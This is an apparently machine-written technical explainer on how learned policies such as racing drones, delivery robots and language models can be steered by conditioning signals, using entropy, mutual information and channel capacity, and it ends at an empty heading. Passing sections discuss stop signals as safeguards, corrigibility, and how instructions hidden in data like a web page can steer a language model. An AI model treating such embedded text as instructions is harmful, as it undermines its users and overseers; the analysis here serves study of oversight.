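# Controllability of a learned policy by a conditioning signal

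## What is a policy, and what is a signal that steers it?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that chooses what a system does in each situation. The rule is usually a neural network, and training fixes it before deployment. A policy is controllable if someone can still direct its behaviour afterwards by giving it a signal, which is an outside input such as an instruction, a numerical setting or a goal. Researchers in robotics, language models and AI safety all study this property, some calling it "controllability" and others "steerability".

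*User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics* (Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and Scaramuzza, 2022) adds a steering signal to a neural network that flies a small racing drone. Neural controllers had outperformed classical ones, but each could perform only the exact task it was trained on. With a classical controller, an engineer could limit the drone's acceleration during a flight by changing a number in the controller's model of the drone. A neural controller had no such number, so the paper's network takes an extra input, a cap on the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, which is the force of the propellers divided by the drone's weight. A drone can just hover at a ratio of 1, and the one in the paper could reach 4.5. Raising the cap changes the flight from gentle to aggressive.

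On a real figure-eight track, the same network flew the drone through a lap in 2.93 seconds with the cap at 4.5, in 4.59 seconds at 1.8, and in 6.52 seconds at 1.13, where the drone had only 13% more thrust than it needs to hover. Calling this drone controllable means that it consistently flies in the way that matches its cap, and that changing the cap changes how it flies. On a square track, however, lowering the cap from 4.5 to 2.7 added only 0.05 seconds to the lap, so the operator had almost no influence on lap time over that range.

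### States, actions and trajectories

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A state is the situation the system faces, and an action is something it can do there. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. In his thermostat example, the state is the room temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and one possible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. The probability of action a in state s is written π(a|s), so for this thermostat π(on|65°F) = 1 and π(on|72°F) = 0. The drone's state consists of its position, velocity and orientation and the location of the next gate. Its action is a command that sets total thrust and how fast to rotate.

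States and actions in sequence make a trajectory: the room at 65°F, heater on, the room at 67°F, heater on, and so forth. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is a product in which the policy and the world take turns:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The π terms describe the policy, and the other terms describe the world, including where things start, how quickly the room warms, and how the air pushes on a drone. A signal to the policy directly changes only the π terms. A drone whose policy follows the cap perfectly can still fly two different laps at the same setting if a gust hits it on one of them.

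Lambert's thermostat becomes steerable once a dial replaces the fixed 70. Z denotes the signal, and z denotes a particular setting of it. The rule is now "heater on if the room is below z", and the policy has the form π(a|s,z). In a room at 65°F, a setting of 70 turns the heater on and a setting of 60 leaves it off, so the action depends on z as well as the state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same form, π(a|s,g), for policies whose extra input is a goal g.

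### A language model as a policy

A language model is already a policy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. It writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the choice of the next token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 to 128,000. The network outputs a probability for every token in that vocabulary, and these probabilities are π(a|s). The chosen token is then added to the end of the text with no element of chance, so all the randomness within a single response comes from the policy.

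The signal is harder to locate in a language model than in the drone. In the formal description in *Hista and Numca* (2026), the model's state includes the system prompt and the user's prompt, where people put their instructions. Z is therefore part of S, and anyone studying control has to say which part of the text counts as the signal. If a user writes "Translate this letter into French" and pastes in the letter, the request is the signal and the letter is part of the situation. Chat models use special tokens to mark who wrote each message, but an instruction inside the letter consists of the same kind of tokens as the user's own instruction. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a family of failures in which a model treats data as instructions to the fact that both arrive through the same channel.

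### Kinds of signal

The drone's cap is a number that sets a limit. Other signals take other forms:

- An instruction is a request in ordinary words, such as "answer in two sentences".
- A system prompt is text that whoever deploys the model places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Lambert's example tells a chatbot to answer always in the style of a pirate.
- A control label is a short code attached to a text. Keskar and colleagues trained a model in 2019 on text that opened with tokens for a domain or style, an early example in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026). Other researchers have used just two labels, one for good text and one for bad.
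- A target return is a demand for a certain total reward over a trajectory. A game-playing policy might receive the number 500 and have to finish with about 500 points, even if it could score more.
- A goal is a state to bring about, such as a position for a robot arm to reach. Murphy describes goals in the form of a sentence, with a reward for how closely the camera image matches it.
- An internal vector is a list of numbers that an engineer adds to the network's intermediate values while it runs, a technique known as activation steering. The vector might be the average difference between those values on polite and on rude text.

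A signal can also have several parts. In *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026), a later drone-racing paper, one policy takes separate inputs for features of the race such as the track and the size of the gates.

These signals differ in who can send them. Only someone with access to the network's internals can add an internal vector, but anyone who can add text to a language model's input can try to instruct it, including the author of a web page the model reads.

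### How a network takes in a signal

Castillo and colleagues explain what an explicit signal changes by imagining a model that lacks one. Its training text comes from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, with no label to tell them apart. The model must infer the source f from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possibilities:

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

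A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise p(Reddit | text) and can make the model continue in that style. Whoever writes the text therefore controls which source the model infers. If the source f is given as an input, the factor p(f | text) drops out, and an ideal model given the label "Wikipedia" predicts p(next token | text, Wikipedia) whatever the style of the text. A real network may still infer the source from the text despite the label.

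There are several ways to connect such an input, and *Feature-wise transformations* (2018) is a guide to the common ones. The simplest joins the signal to the rest of the input as extra numbers. A network works in layers, each of which multiplies incoming numbers by learned weights, so a first layer that receives the observation x and the signal z side by side computes Wₓx + W_z z. The signal contributes a shift and nothing more at that point, and if it matters only near the output, the network has to carry it unaltered through every layer between. An alternative is to let the signal act on the layers themselves, by scaling their values as well as shifting them. This is feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM:

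FiLM(x) = γ(z) ⊙ x + β(z)

Here x stands for the values inside a layer, ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and a small network computes the scales γ and shifts β from the signal. With γ = 0.5 and β = −1, a value of 4 becomes 1. If γ and β are both zero, the value becomes 0 whatever it was before.

The choice affected the drone's performance. For comparison, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 14 fixed caps between 1.6 and 4.5. In simulation, a single network with the cap joined to its input was on average 2.63% slower than these specialists. A network with FiLM alone was 2.80% slower, and one with both connections was only 0.54% slower. These gaps are small and compare the best of three training runs, so the crashes are more informative. At the lowest cap, only the networks with FiLM completed a lap, while the others flew into the ground.

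A language model needs no special connection for a signal given as text. Its attention mechanism uses earlier tokens to compute the next one, so an instruction influences later tokens as any other earlier text does. Castillo and colleagues instead built a separate route for the signal. One part of their network processes only the signal, and the part that generates text can use the first part's output but cannot alter it.

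### Learning from labelled examples or from reward

A connection gives the signal a way in. Training has to give it a meaning, and there are two broad ways to do so.

Each labelled example contains a state, a signal and the recorded action. Training raises π(a|s,z) for that action. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, and it learns to use the signal to the extent that the signal helps predict them. If every drone in the recordings flew the same way whatever its signal, the policy would learn nothing from the signal.

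When a policy is trained with reward, it chooses its own actions and a formula or another model scores the result. The drone learned this way in a simulator that ran 100 copies at once. Its reward rose with progress towards the next gate and with pointing the camera in the desired direction. The reward fell for crashing and for commanding more thrust than the cap allowed, and the thrust penalty grew exponentially with the excess. The cap was therefore both an input to the network and a term in the reward. If the reward had not included the cap, the same style of flying would have been best at every setting, and using the cap input would not have improved the network's score. Training penalized thrust above the cap but did not prevent it, so the drone had to learn to stay within the limit.

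According to Lambert, training a language model on example answers adjusts it token by token towards one particular response, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer, scores each response as a whole, and the model also learns what to avoid.

### Entropy and the two demands

To say how far a signal settles behaviour, one needs a measure of uncertainty. The standard one is entropy, written H and counted in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is

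H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question settles the outcome. A fair four-sided die has 2 bits, because it takes two such questions, first whether the result is above two and then which of the two remaining numbers it is. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

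In this example, a policy has four possible actions in some state, and an operator sends each of four signals equally often. The table gives the uncertainty about the action for an onlooker who knows both the state and the signal, and for one who knows only the state.

| Policy | Bits, signal known | Bits, signal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Each signal brings out its own action | 0 | 2 |
| Every signal brings out the same action | 0 | 0 |
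| A die decides, whatever the signal | 2 | 2 |
| The signal picks one of two pairs, and a coin decides within the pair | 1 | 2 |

Controllability requires both determinism per signal, meaning low entropy H(A|S,Z) when the signal is known, and variety across signals, meaning high entropy H(A|S) when it is unknown. Only the policy in the top row has both. The difference between the columns is the conditional mutual information, which a formal definition can build on.

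The measured uncertainty of a language model's policy depends on what counts as one action. *CPGD* (2025) distinguishes between treating each token as an action and treating the whole response as one. With an average uncertainty of 0.05 bits per token, each token is almost deterministic, but a 400-token response has 20 bits of uncertainty, as much as a choice among about a million equally likely responses.

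A policy can easily meet either demand alone, by always doing the same thing to be deterministic or by acting at random to be varied. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) similarly reports that many imitation methods for learning diverse behaviour from recordings captured the diversity but gave no way to choose among the behaviours.

An overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for what the system does, has reason to want both. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals later. When an overseer uses the policy to achieve those goals, reliability requires determinism, and changing the goal is useless unless the policy can do something else. The definition applies only loosely here, because Chin and colleagues are concerned with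 people's control over what they care about, which they think people could keep even without direct control of AI systems.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define controllability more from an overseer's point of view. They call a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably stop, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs. A stop signal that works nine times in ten is a poor safeguard because it may fail when stopping matters most. They also require the system to do its ordinary work when no such signal is present. Without this condition, a drone that never left the ground would count as controllable, since it would obey every order to land.

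## When does a policy count as controllable?

The two demands, determinism per signal and variety across signals, combine into one number, the conditional mutual information between the action and the signal:

I(A;Z|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z)

This formula takes how much behaviour varies in a situation and subtracts how much it still varies once the signal is given. Touchette and Lloyd apply the same formula to a physical system and its controller in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, and call the second term the control loss. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) use it in *ReSteer* for robots that take instructions in words.

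### Four signals at a crossroads

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a crossroads. Its operator can signal north, east, south or west, and uses each signal equally often. The score in the table is the mutual information, in bits.

| What the robot does | Bits, signal unknown | Bits, signal known | Score | Trips on the requested road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a road at random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
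| Always goes north | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Takes the requested road | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Takes the requested road 85% of the time and each other road 5% | 2 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 85% |
| Always takes the opposite road | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

For the robot that obeys 85% of the time, the uncertainty remaining once the signal is known is −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 bits. Errors on 15% of trips therefore lower the score by more than 40%. About 0.61 bits of that loss come from not knowing whether the robot will obey, and the other 0.24 bits come from not knowing which wrong road it will take if it doesn't.

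Mutual information is symmetric, so the score also measures how much an onlooker learns about the signal by seeing the robot's choice. The score therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty about the signal. With four equally frequent signals, the score is at most 2 bits, even for a policy with thousands of behaviours.

However, a score of 2 bits does not guarantee that the signal fully determines the action. At a junction with 32 roads, each of four signals might narrow the choice to its own group of eight, from which the robot picks at random. The score is 5 − 3 = 2 bits, the same as for the obedient robot at the crossroads. *ReSteer* also divides the score by H(A|S) to give the share of the uncertainty that the signal resolves. That share is 100% at the crossroads and 40% at the larger junction.

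### The signal has to produce what its sender meant

The robot in the bottom row of the table has a perfect score even though it always takes the road opposite to the one the operator wants. The formula comes from communication theory, which is concerned with whether a receiver can tell which message the sender chose, regardless of what the message means. Weaver (1949) called the part this leaves out the problem of effectiveness, which is whether the meaning conveyed "leads to the desired conduct". Controllability therefore needs a third condition, that the signal produces what its sender meant by it. Formally, each signal has a set of actions that would fulfil it in a given situation, and the policy must choose one of them with high probability.

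No refinement of the information score can replace this condition. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies a person who pursues a goal through an interface, and measures how much the outcome reveals about the goal. Its smallest example has two goals. A working interface delivers the intended outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals, so the outcome reveals 0.9 bits on average. If someone rewires the interface so that each goal leads to the other's outcome, the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. The paper proves more generally that if a statistic stays the same when the goals swap labels, no value of it can guarantee any success.

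In the other direction there is a guarantee, because a policy cannot reliably do what each signal asks without its behaviour revealing the signal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive this from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors in guessing to missing information. Take N equally frequent signals, let each behaviour fulfil at most one of them, and let p be the average success rate, no lower than chance. Then

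I ≥ log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With four signals and 85% success, the bound is 1.15 bits, which is exactly the score in the table, because spreading the errors evenly is the worst case. A robot that is right 85% of the time and otherwise goes one road too far clockwise scores 1.39 bits. So does a robot that is right 15% of the time and one road too far clockwise on the other 85% of trips.

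An operator who knows about the reversal can control the reversed robot perfectly by saying "south" to send it north, so the third condition concerns the policy and its sender together. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a keyboard with shuffled keys. Each key still types one character, so a keypress carries as much information about the text as before, but the keyboard is harder to use. A typist could learn the new layout in time, but nobody could learn an arbitrary remapping of every request a person might make to a language model.

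Reddy and colleagues tried to detect bad interfaces without knowing what users want. They assumed that people send noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, so their score includes a term for how closely the commands depend on the situation. On 540,000 examples of people typing, playing video games and steering simulated robots, the combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with success at the task. The score is useful when the task is unknown, but when the user's intention is known, checking the outcome against it is far more direct.

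### Why the situation matters

The score is an average over situations:

I(A;Z|S) = Σ_s p(s) × I(A;Z|S=s)

A robot that obeys the signal perfectly at half of all crossroads and always goes north at the rest averages 1 bit. A robot also averages 1 bit if the signal selects one of two pairs of roads at every crossroads and a coin flip decides between the roads in that pair. The average doesn't show where the signal works, so the values for single situations are more informative than their mean.

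Leaving the situation out of the formula would be worse, because a policy could then score high while ignoring the instruction. In many collections of robot recordings, each scene appears with only one task, so the kitchen with the bowl on the table always comes with "pick up the bowl". A policy trained on them could choose the right action from the scene alone, and the plain mutual information I(A;Z) would still be high. Conditioning on the situation prevents this. But if every test scene also has only one instruction, the scene determines the signal, and even a policy that follows every instruction perfectly scores 0.

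To test whether a signal controls a policy, the tester has to vary the signal independently of the situation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) likewise argue in *Empowerment* that measuring an agent's influence on its surroundings requires setting the input and observing what follows, because merely observed inputs and outputs may share a common cause.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran this kind of test on four robot policies by keeping the scene fixed and changing the object named in the instruction. One policy, GR00T N1.7, succeeded on 98.5% of simulated trials with its original instructions. When the instruction named a different visible object, the robot went for the original object in 96.5% of trials and the newly named one in 1.3%. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut success on the original task to 52.8%, so the words did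 affect the robot's behaviour. The mutual information between the signal and a policy's behaviour can thus be well above zero even when the policy fails the third condition almost completely.

### Signal frequencies and channel capacity

The score also depends on how often the sender uses each signal. If the operator at the crossroads signals north 97% of the time and each other direction 1%, a perfectly obedient robot scores 0.24 bits instead of 2, because it nearly always goes north. The effect is severe for emergency signals, which are rarely used but may matter most. If an operator presses stop once in a thousand decisions and otherwise lets the machine carry on, a stop button that always works scores 0.011 bits and a disconnected one scores 0.

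A standard way to remove the dependence on usage is to take the highest score that any set of signal frequencies could give. This maximum is the channel capacity:

C(s) = max over p(z) of I(A;Z|S=s)

In communication engineering, capacity is the greatest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably. Salge and colleagues compute it from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses, a quantity known as empowerment. For a controllable policy, the input is the signal and the output is the policy's action. (A proposed measure of corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction, applies the same idea to people's influence over the policy that an AI system will have later.)

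If every signal produces one fixed behaviour, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinct behaviours. It is 2 bits for the obedient robot at the crossroads and 1 bit for a working stop button, however rarely anyone presses it. If the responses are partly random, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity. It starts from a set of signal frequencies and repeatedly shifts weight towards the signals whose effects differ most from the average behaviour. For a stop signal that works nine times in ten, paired with a carry-on signal that always works, the capacity is 0.76 bits, reached when the sender uses stop about 46% of the time. No real operator would use stop that often, but these frequencies serve only to calculate how much influence the signal could have.

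Capacity can stay high even when an important signal fails, because it is calculated for the best mix of signals, which can leave out those that work badly. A machine with 100 commands that each have a distinct effect has a capacity of 6.64 bits. If its stop command breaks and does the same thing as another command, the capacity falls only to 6.63 bits. Both measures treat signals as interchangeable, so the success rate of a signal that must work has to be measured separately.

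### Differences in behaviour that do not matter

Information scores count any detectable difference, however slight. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that maximize such a score by giving a simulated robot a random signal and no task, and rewarding it for behaving in a way that reveals the signal. A four-legged robot trained this way learned to strike different poses on the spot but never learned to walk. Small differences in its joint angles were enough to identify the signal, and they were easier to learn than walking in different directions. Scaling the differences up or down doesn't change mutual information, so a movement of a millimetre can score as high as one of a metre.

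Capacity can even favour the wrong kind of control. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot assistant decides which parts of an environment respond to a person. It can enable either a board of seven switches irrelevant to anything the person wants or the moves that lead to the person's four possible goals. With the board, the person has eight options at each step (flip one of the switches or none), so three steps give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The useful moves give only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes capacity would therefore enable the switches, and the person could not reach any of the goals.

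The remedy is to sort behaviour into the classes that matter and compute the score on those classes. At the junction with 32 roads, suppose each group of eight roads leads to its own district and the operator cares only about the district. The entropy without the signal falls from 5 bits to 2, and the entropy given the signal falls from 3 bits to 0. The score is still 2 bits, but the signal now fully determines the district. Sorting can lower the score but never raise it.

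Touchette and Lloyd use this approach for systems that vary continuously. They call a system perfectly controllable to accuracy Δ if, for every target state, some control brings the system within a distance Δ of the target with certainty. Whether a system counts as controllable can therefore depend on Δ. On the square track, the racing drone's laps at caps of 4.5 and 2.7 differed by 0.05 seconds, which would count as a difference at an accuracy of 0.01 seconds but not at 0.5 seconds. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes another option, which is to use a "sensor" to select the components of the state that one wants to control and compute capacity for those components alone.

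Park and colleagues consider it a drawback that the designer has to choose the classes. If a robot's reward depends only on its position on the floor, it learns to move around and neglects everything else it could do. They propose rewarding differences in proportion to how much the robot's state changes, so the designer doesn't have to list the relevant components. This method still assumes that large changes matter more than small ones, which is reasonable for walking but would not suit a surgical robot.

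### Signals the policy has not met before

Every score so far requires a list of signals. That list can be complete for a robot with four buttons, but nobody can write down every instruction a person might give in words. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes between instructions that use new wording, refer to things absent from training, or combine familiar skills in a new way. A high score on familiar instructions does not guarantee that the policy will follow any of these.

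Rewording an instruction can greatly lower a policy's success rate. *Colosseum V2* (2026) tested π₀.₅, a policy that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on two-arm tasks. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered the success rate by 63.6% relative to the original wording, and replacing it with random English words lowered it by 91.2%. The success rate of another policy, ACT, barely fell under any change of wording, which *Colosseum V2* says is likely because ACT ignores the instruction altogether.

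ACT's stability is therefore not evidence of control. A controllable policy should behave similarly when the same request is reworded and differently when the request changes, so a test has to include both rewordings and different requests. The third condition doesn't determine how the policy should respond to random words, because no sender meant anything by them. The designer has to decide whether the policy should then stop, ask for clarification or carry on.

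### Predictability and controllability

*On corrigibility and its basin* (Hobson, 2022), a post on the online forum LessWrong, divides the subject differently. It proposes calling an agent corrigible if others can easily optimize over it, meaning that they can easily choose its inputs to get the results they want. Hobson splits corrigibility into predictability and controllability, and illustrates both with very small programs.

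Get_Random_Bits is unpredictable, so nobody can plan precisely around its output. Return_Zeros is entirely predictable, but no input changes its output. Return_Input, which outputs whatever it receives, is both predictable and controllable. Mutual information is consistent with this classification. With n bits of input and output, it is n − n = 0 for Get_Random_Bits, 0 − 0 = 0 for Return_Zeros and n − 0 = n for Return_Input. Hobson's predictability corresponds to determinism per signal, and his controllability corresponds to variety that the signal causes. His "controllability" is narrower than the property defined here, which requires both of these and the correct meaning.

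The two accounts differ because entropy depends on the policy's probabilities, whereas Hobson's predictability depends on what the controller knows. Suppose a program scrambles its input by a fixed, complicated rule that gives a different output for every input. Its output has no entropy once the input is known, and it scores the full n bits. But the output looks random to a person who cannot work out the rule. That person could not find the input that gives a desired output, so the program is not easy to optimize over, despite its perfect score. The word "easy" in Hobson's definition therefore partly overlaps with the third condition. However, the definition gives no unit or formula for ease, so it cannot be used to rank two policies that are both fairly easy to use.

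Hobson also allows for inexact predictions. Nobody can predict the output of Get_Random_Bits, but anyone can be confident that it will not break out of its computer and take over the internet. The program has high entropy over bit strings but almost none over the classes of outcome that matter for safety.

His last program, Run_Python_Script, runs whatever code it is given as input. Measured by mutual information, it can be no more controllable than Return_Input, and it is usually less so because many scripts crash or produce the same output. Hobson still considers it more controllable for anyone who knows Python and is not all-knowing. A person who does not know the trillionth digit of pi cannot make Return_Input print it, but could write a script that calculates it. Similarly, a delivery robot that accepts "take this to the station" may receive no more bits from its operator than one that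 needs a direction at every crossroads, but only the second robot's operator has to know the way.

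## Should the same signal always produce the same output?

Whether a policy shows determinism per signal depends on what counts as the same action. Suppose a user twice asks an AI assistant to book a table for two at seven. "Deterministic" can then mean any of three things:

- Identical tokens: the assistant produces exactly the same text both times.
- The same kind of behaviour: the wording varies, but each time the assistant sends the restaurant a request for two people at seven.
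- The same outcome in the world: each time the user gets the table.

Outputs with identical tokens show the same kind of behaviour, but outputs with different tokens can too. Even identical tokens don't guarantee the same outcome. For example, when an assistant tries to book a table on two evenings, the restaurant may be full on the second. The outcome can also stay the same while the behaviour varies, as when the assistant books online once and by email the next time.

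Tests measure different senses of "same output". *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) uses a simple test for the same kind of behaviour, repeating multiple-choice questions and checking whether a model picks the same letter each time.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model gives every candidate token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly differences in score affect the choice. For two tokens whose scores differ by d, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one are

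odds = e^(d/T)

With d = 2, the leading token has a probability of 98% at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. At T = 0, the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, the same prompt should then always give the same text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test of this on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first split changed the wording but not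 the fact. The entropy at that token was only 0.07 bits, but the entropy across 80 different responses can be as high as 6.3 bits.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In language models, the order depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together, because the fastest way to divide up the work changes with the batch size. The batch size changes with how many other people are using the server. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different word. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order varies because a graphics processor adds up the results of parallel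 calculations in whatever order they finish. It points out that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gives exactly the same result.

Someone who knew every request in the batch could therefore predict the output exactly, but an individual user cannot. The answer depends on what the observer knows, as with Hobson's notion of predictability.

The lab fixed this by rewriting the low-level routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 responses were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the server took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026)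 warns that evaluations and automated grading still rely on greedy decoding being reproducible when it often is not.

Test accuracy can vary widely between hardware and batch configurations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this variation. For one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on four processors, the standard deviation in accuracy was 8.39 percentage points on AIME'24, or two to three of its 30 competition problems. On another mathematics test, with 500 problems, it was 1.41 points.

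### When a signal asks for chance

Some requests have no single correct output. A user who asks for a fair coin flip wants heads half the time, and a model that answers "heads" every time fails the request even though it is perfectly deterministic. The target is then a probability distribution, which the signal determines. If q is the distribution that the signal asks for and p is the one the policy produces, a standard measure of the error is the total variation distance:

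TV(p,q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The error runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The model that always answers "heads" has an error of 0.5. An instruction with one correct output is the special case in which q puts all its probability on that output.

A disobedient policy can score higher on mutual information than an obedient one. Suppose a user sends "say heads", "say tails" and "flip a coin" equally often. An obedient policy scores 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 bits, because the coin flip leaves 1 bit of uncertainty a third of the time. A policy that always answers the third request with "heads" scores 0.92 bits. Evaluating a request for a random output therefore requires comparing the policy's output distribution with the requested one.

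A task may also require randomness without saying so. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) gave five models a genetics problem in which a short piece of genetic sequence matches genes A and B equally well. Of the pieces that match only one gene, 1,000 came from A and 1,500 from B. To keep the totals in proportion, a model should assign ambiguous pieces to A 40% of the time. All five models worked this out but then almost never chose A. Games such as rock-paper-scissors also require randomness, because an opponent can exploit any fixed choice.

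When a user asks for a varied set of stories, many output distributions are acceptable, provided the stories differ in ways that matter to the reader, because nobody can state the correct probability of each plot. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) points out, however, that a model standing in for people in an economic simulation has to produce each outcome at the right rate, so varied output alone is not enough.

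### How well models sample on request

Models are poor at varying their answers with a requested probability, even in the simplest case. Yang and Zhang asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, using a separate call for each answer. When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. As it rose past 50%, they switched almost completely to "1". Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum of 2 had essentially no effect.

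*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows why temperature helps so little. In some of its tests on GPT-4o, the scores of the two leading options were more than 14 apart. By the formula above, a gap of 14 gives the second option less than one chance in a million at T = 1 and about one in 1,100 at T = 2. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17.

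The model still responded to the request. When Jang and colleagues changed the target from 70% A and 30% B to the reverse, it went from always answering A to always answering B. It could also describe the distributions it failed to produce. On five tasks, its descriptions had an average error of 0.03, while eight ways of asking for single samples all gave errors of 0.43 or more. Instruction training makes the sampling error worse, although base models without it were not reliable either.

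Broader tests give similar results:

- Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 samples each. When each sample came from a separate call, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution.
- Abaskohi and colleagues set 448 tasks, including shuffling short lists and predicting the output of programs that use random numbers. They counted a task as passed if 100 samples were statistically compatible with the true distribution. No model passed 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, with reasoning turned off. Reasoning raised scores somewhat.

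Asking for many samples in one response helps, because the model can see its earlier answers and compensate for them. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the median model passed for 7% of the distributions with this method, and the best passed for 40%. But the compensation makes the samples too regular. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being "1", most models' totals clustered heavily at exactly one "1". Independent draws would give exactly one "1" only 35% of the time.

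Taking the randomness from elsewhere is more dependable. Yang and Zhang found that models produced the correct distribution when asked to write code to make the choice. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompt that tells the model to write a random string before it reasons and answers, so that the string can supply the randomness. An outside random number also makes the policy easier to analyse, because the request and the number together can fully determine its answer.

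Training can change the model's own probabilities. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which gave heads a probability of 67.8% when asked to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because either answer to a single flip is acceptable. One common method generates a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response receives the same score for how well the whole group matches the target, none is above average and the model learns nothing.

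Arabi and colleagues therefore score each response separately:

reward = 2 × (requested probability of this outcome − its share among the other responses)

If 41 of 64 fair coin flips come up heads, each heads response receives −0.27 and each tails response +0.30, so training makes tails more likely. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training lowered the model's probability of heads to 4.1%, which is much closer but still eight times too high. On types of distribution absent from training, the median error was 0.38 after subtracting the error a perfect sampler would show by chance. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that training on artificial distributions improves sampling from unfamiliar ones.

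### Raising and lowering certainty on instruction

Although models rarely match a requested distribution, some can make their choices more or less random when told to. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction*, presented at ICML in 2026, gave a range of open-source models a choice between two options with no correct answer and instructed each model to make its output either as certain or as uncertain as possible.

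Several models shifted their entropy in the instructed direction, and more explicit instructions worked better. This control is coarse, as the title indicates, because a model could pass by moving from 0.2 bits to 0.4 when instructed to produce the 1 bit of a fair coin. The right entropy also doesn't guarantee the right distribution, since a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has the same entropy as one that lands heads 10% of the time.

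The researchers also compared the networks' internal values under the different instructions and found a linear direction (a fixed pattern of changes across those values) associated with certainty. Activation steering along this direction changed the entropy even when the prompt contained no instruction about certainty, so the direction causally affects how random the choice is.

A network can represent its uncertainty in a form that does not control it, so any effect on the output has to be tested. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found internal values that tracked the entropy of a model's next token. Steering along them changed the output entropy only slightly, while steering the values that represented how surprising the latest token was did affect it.

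### Oversight, testing and creative work

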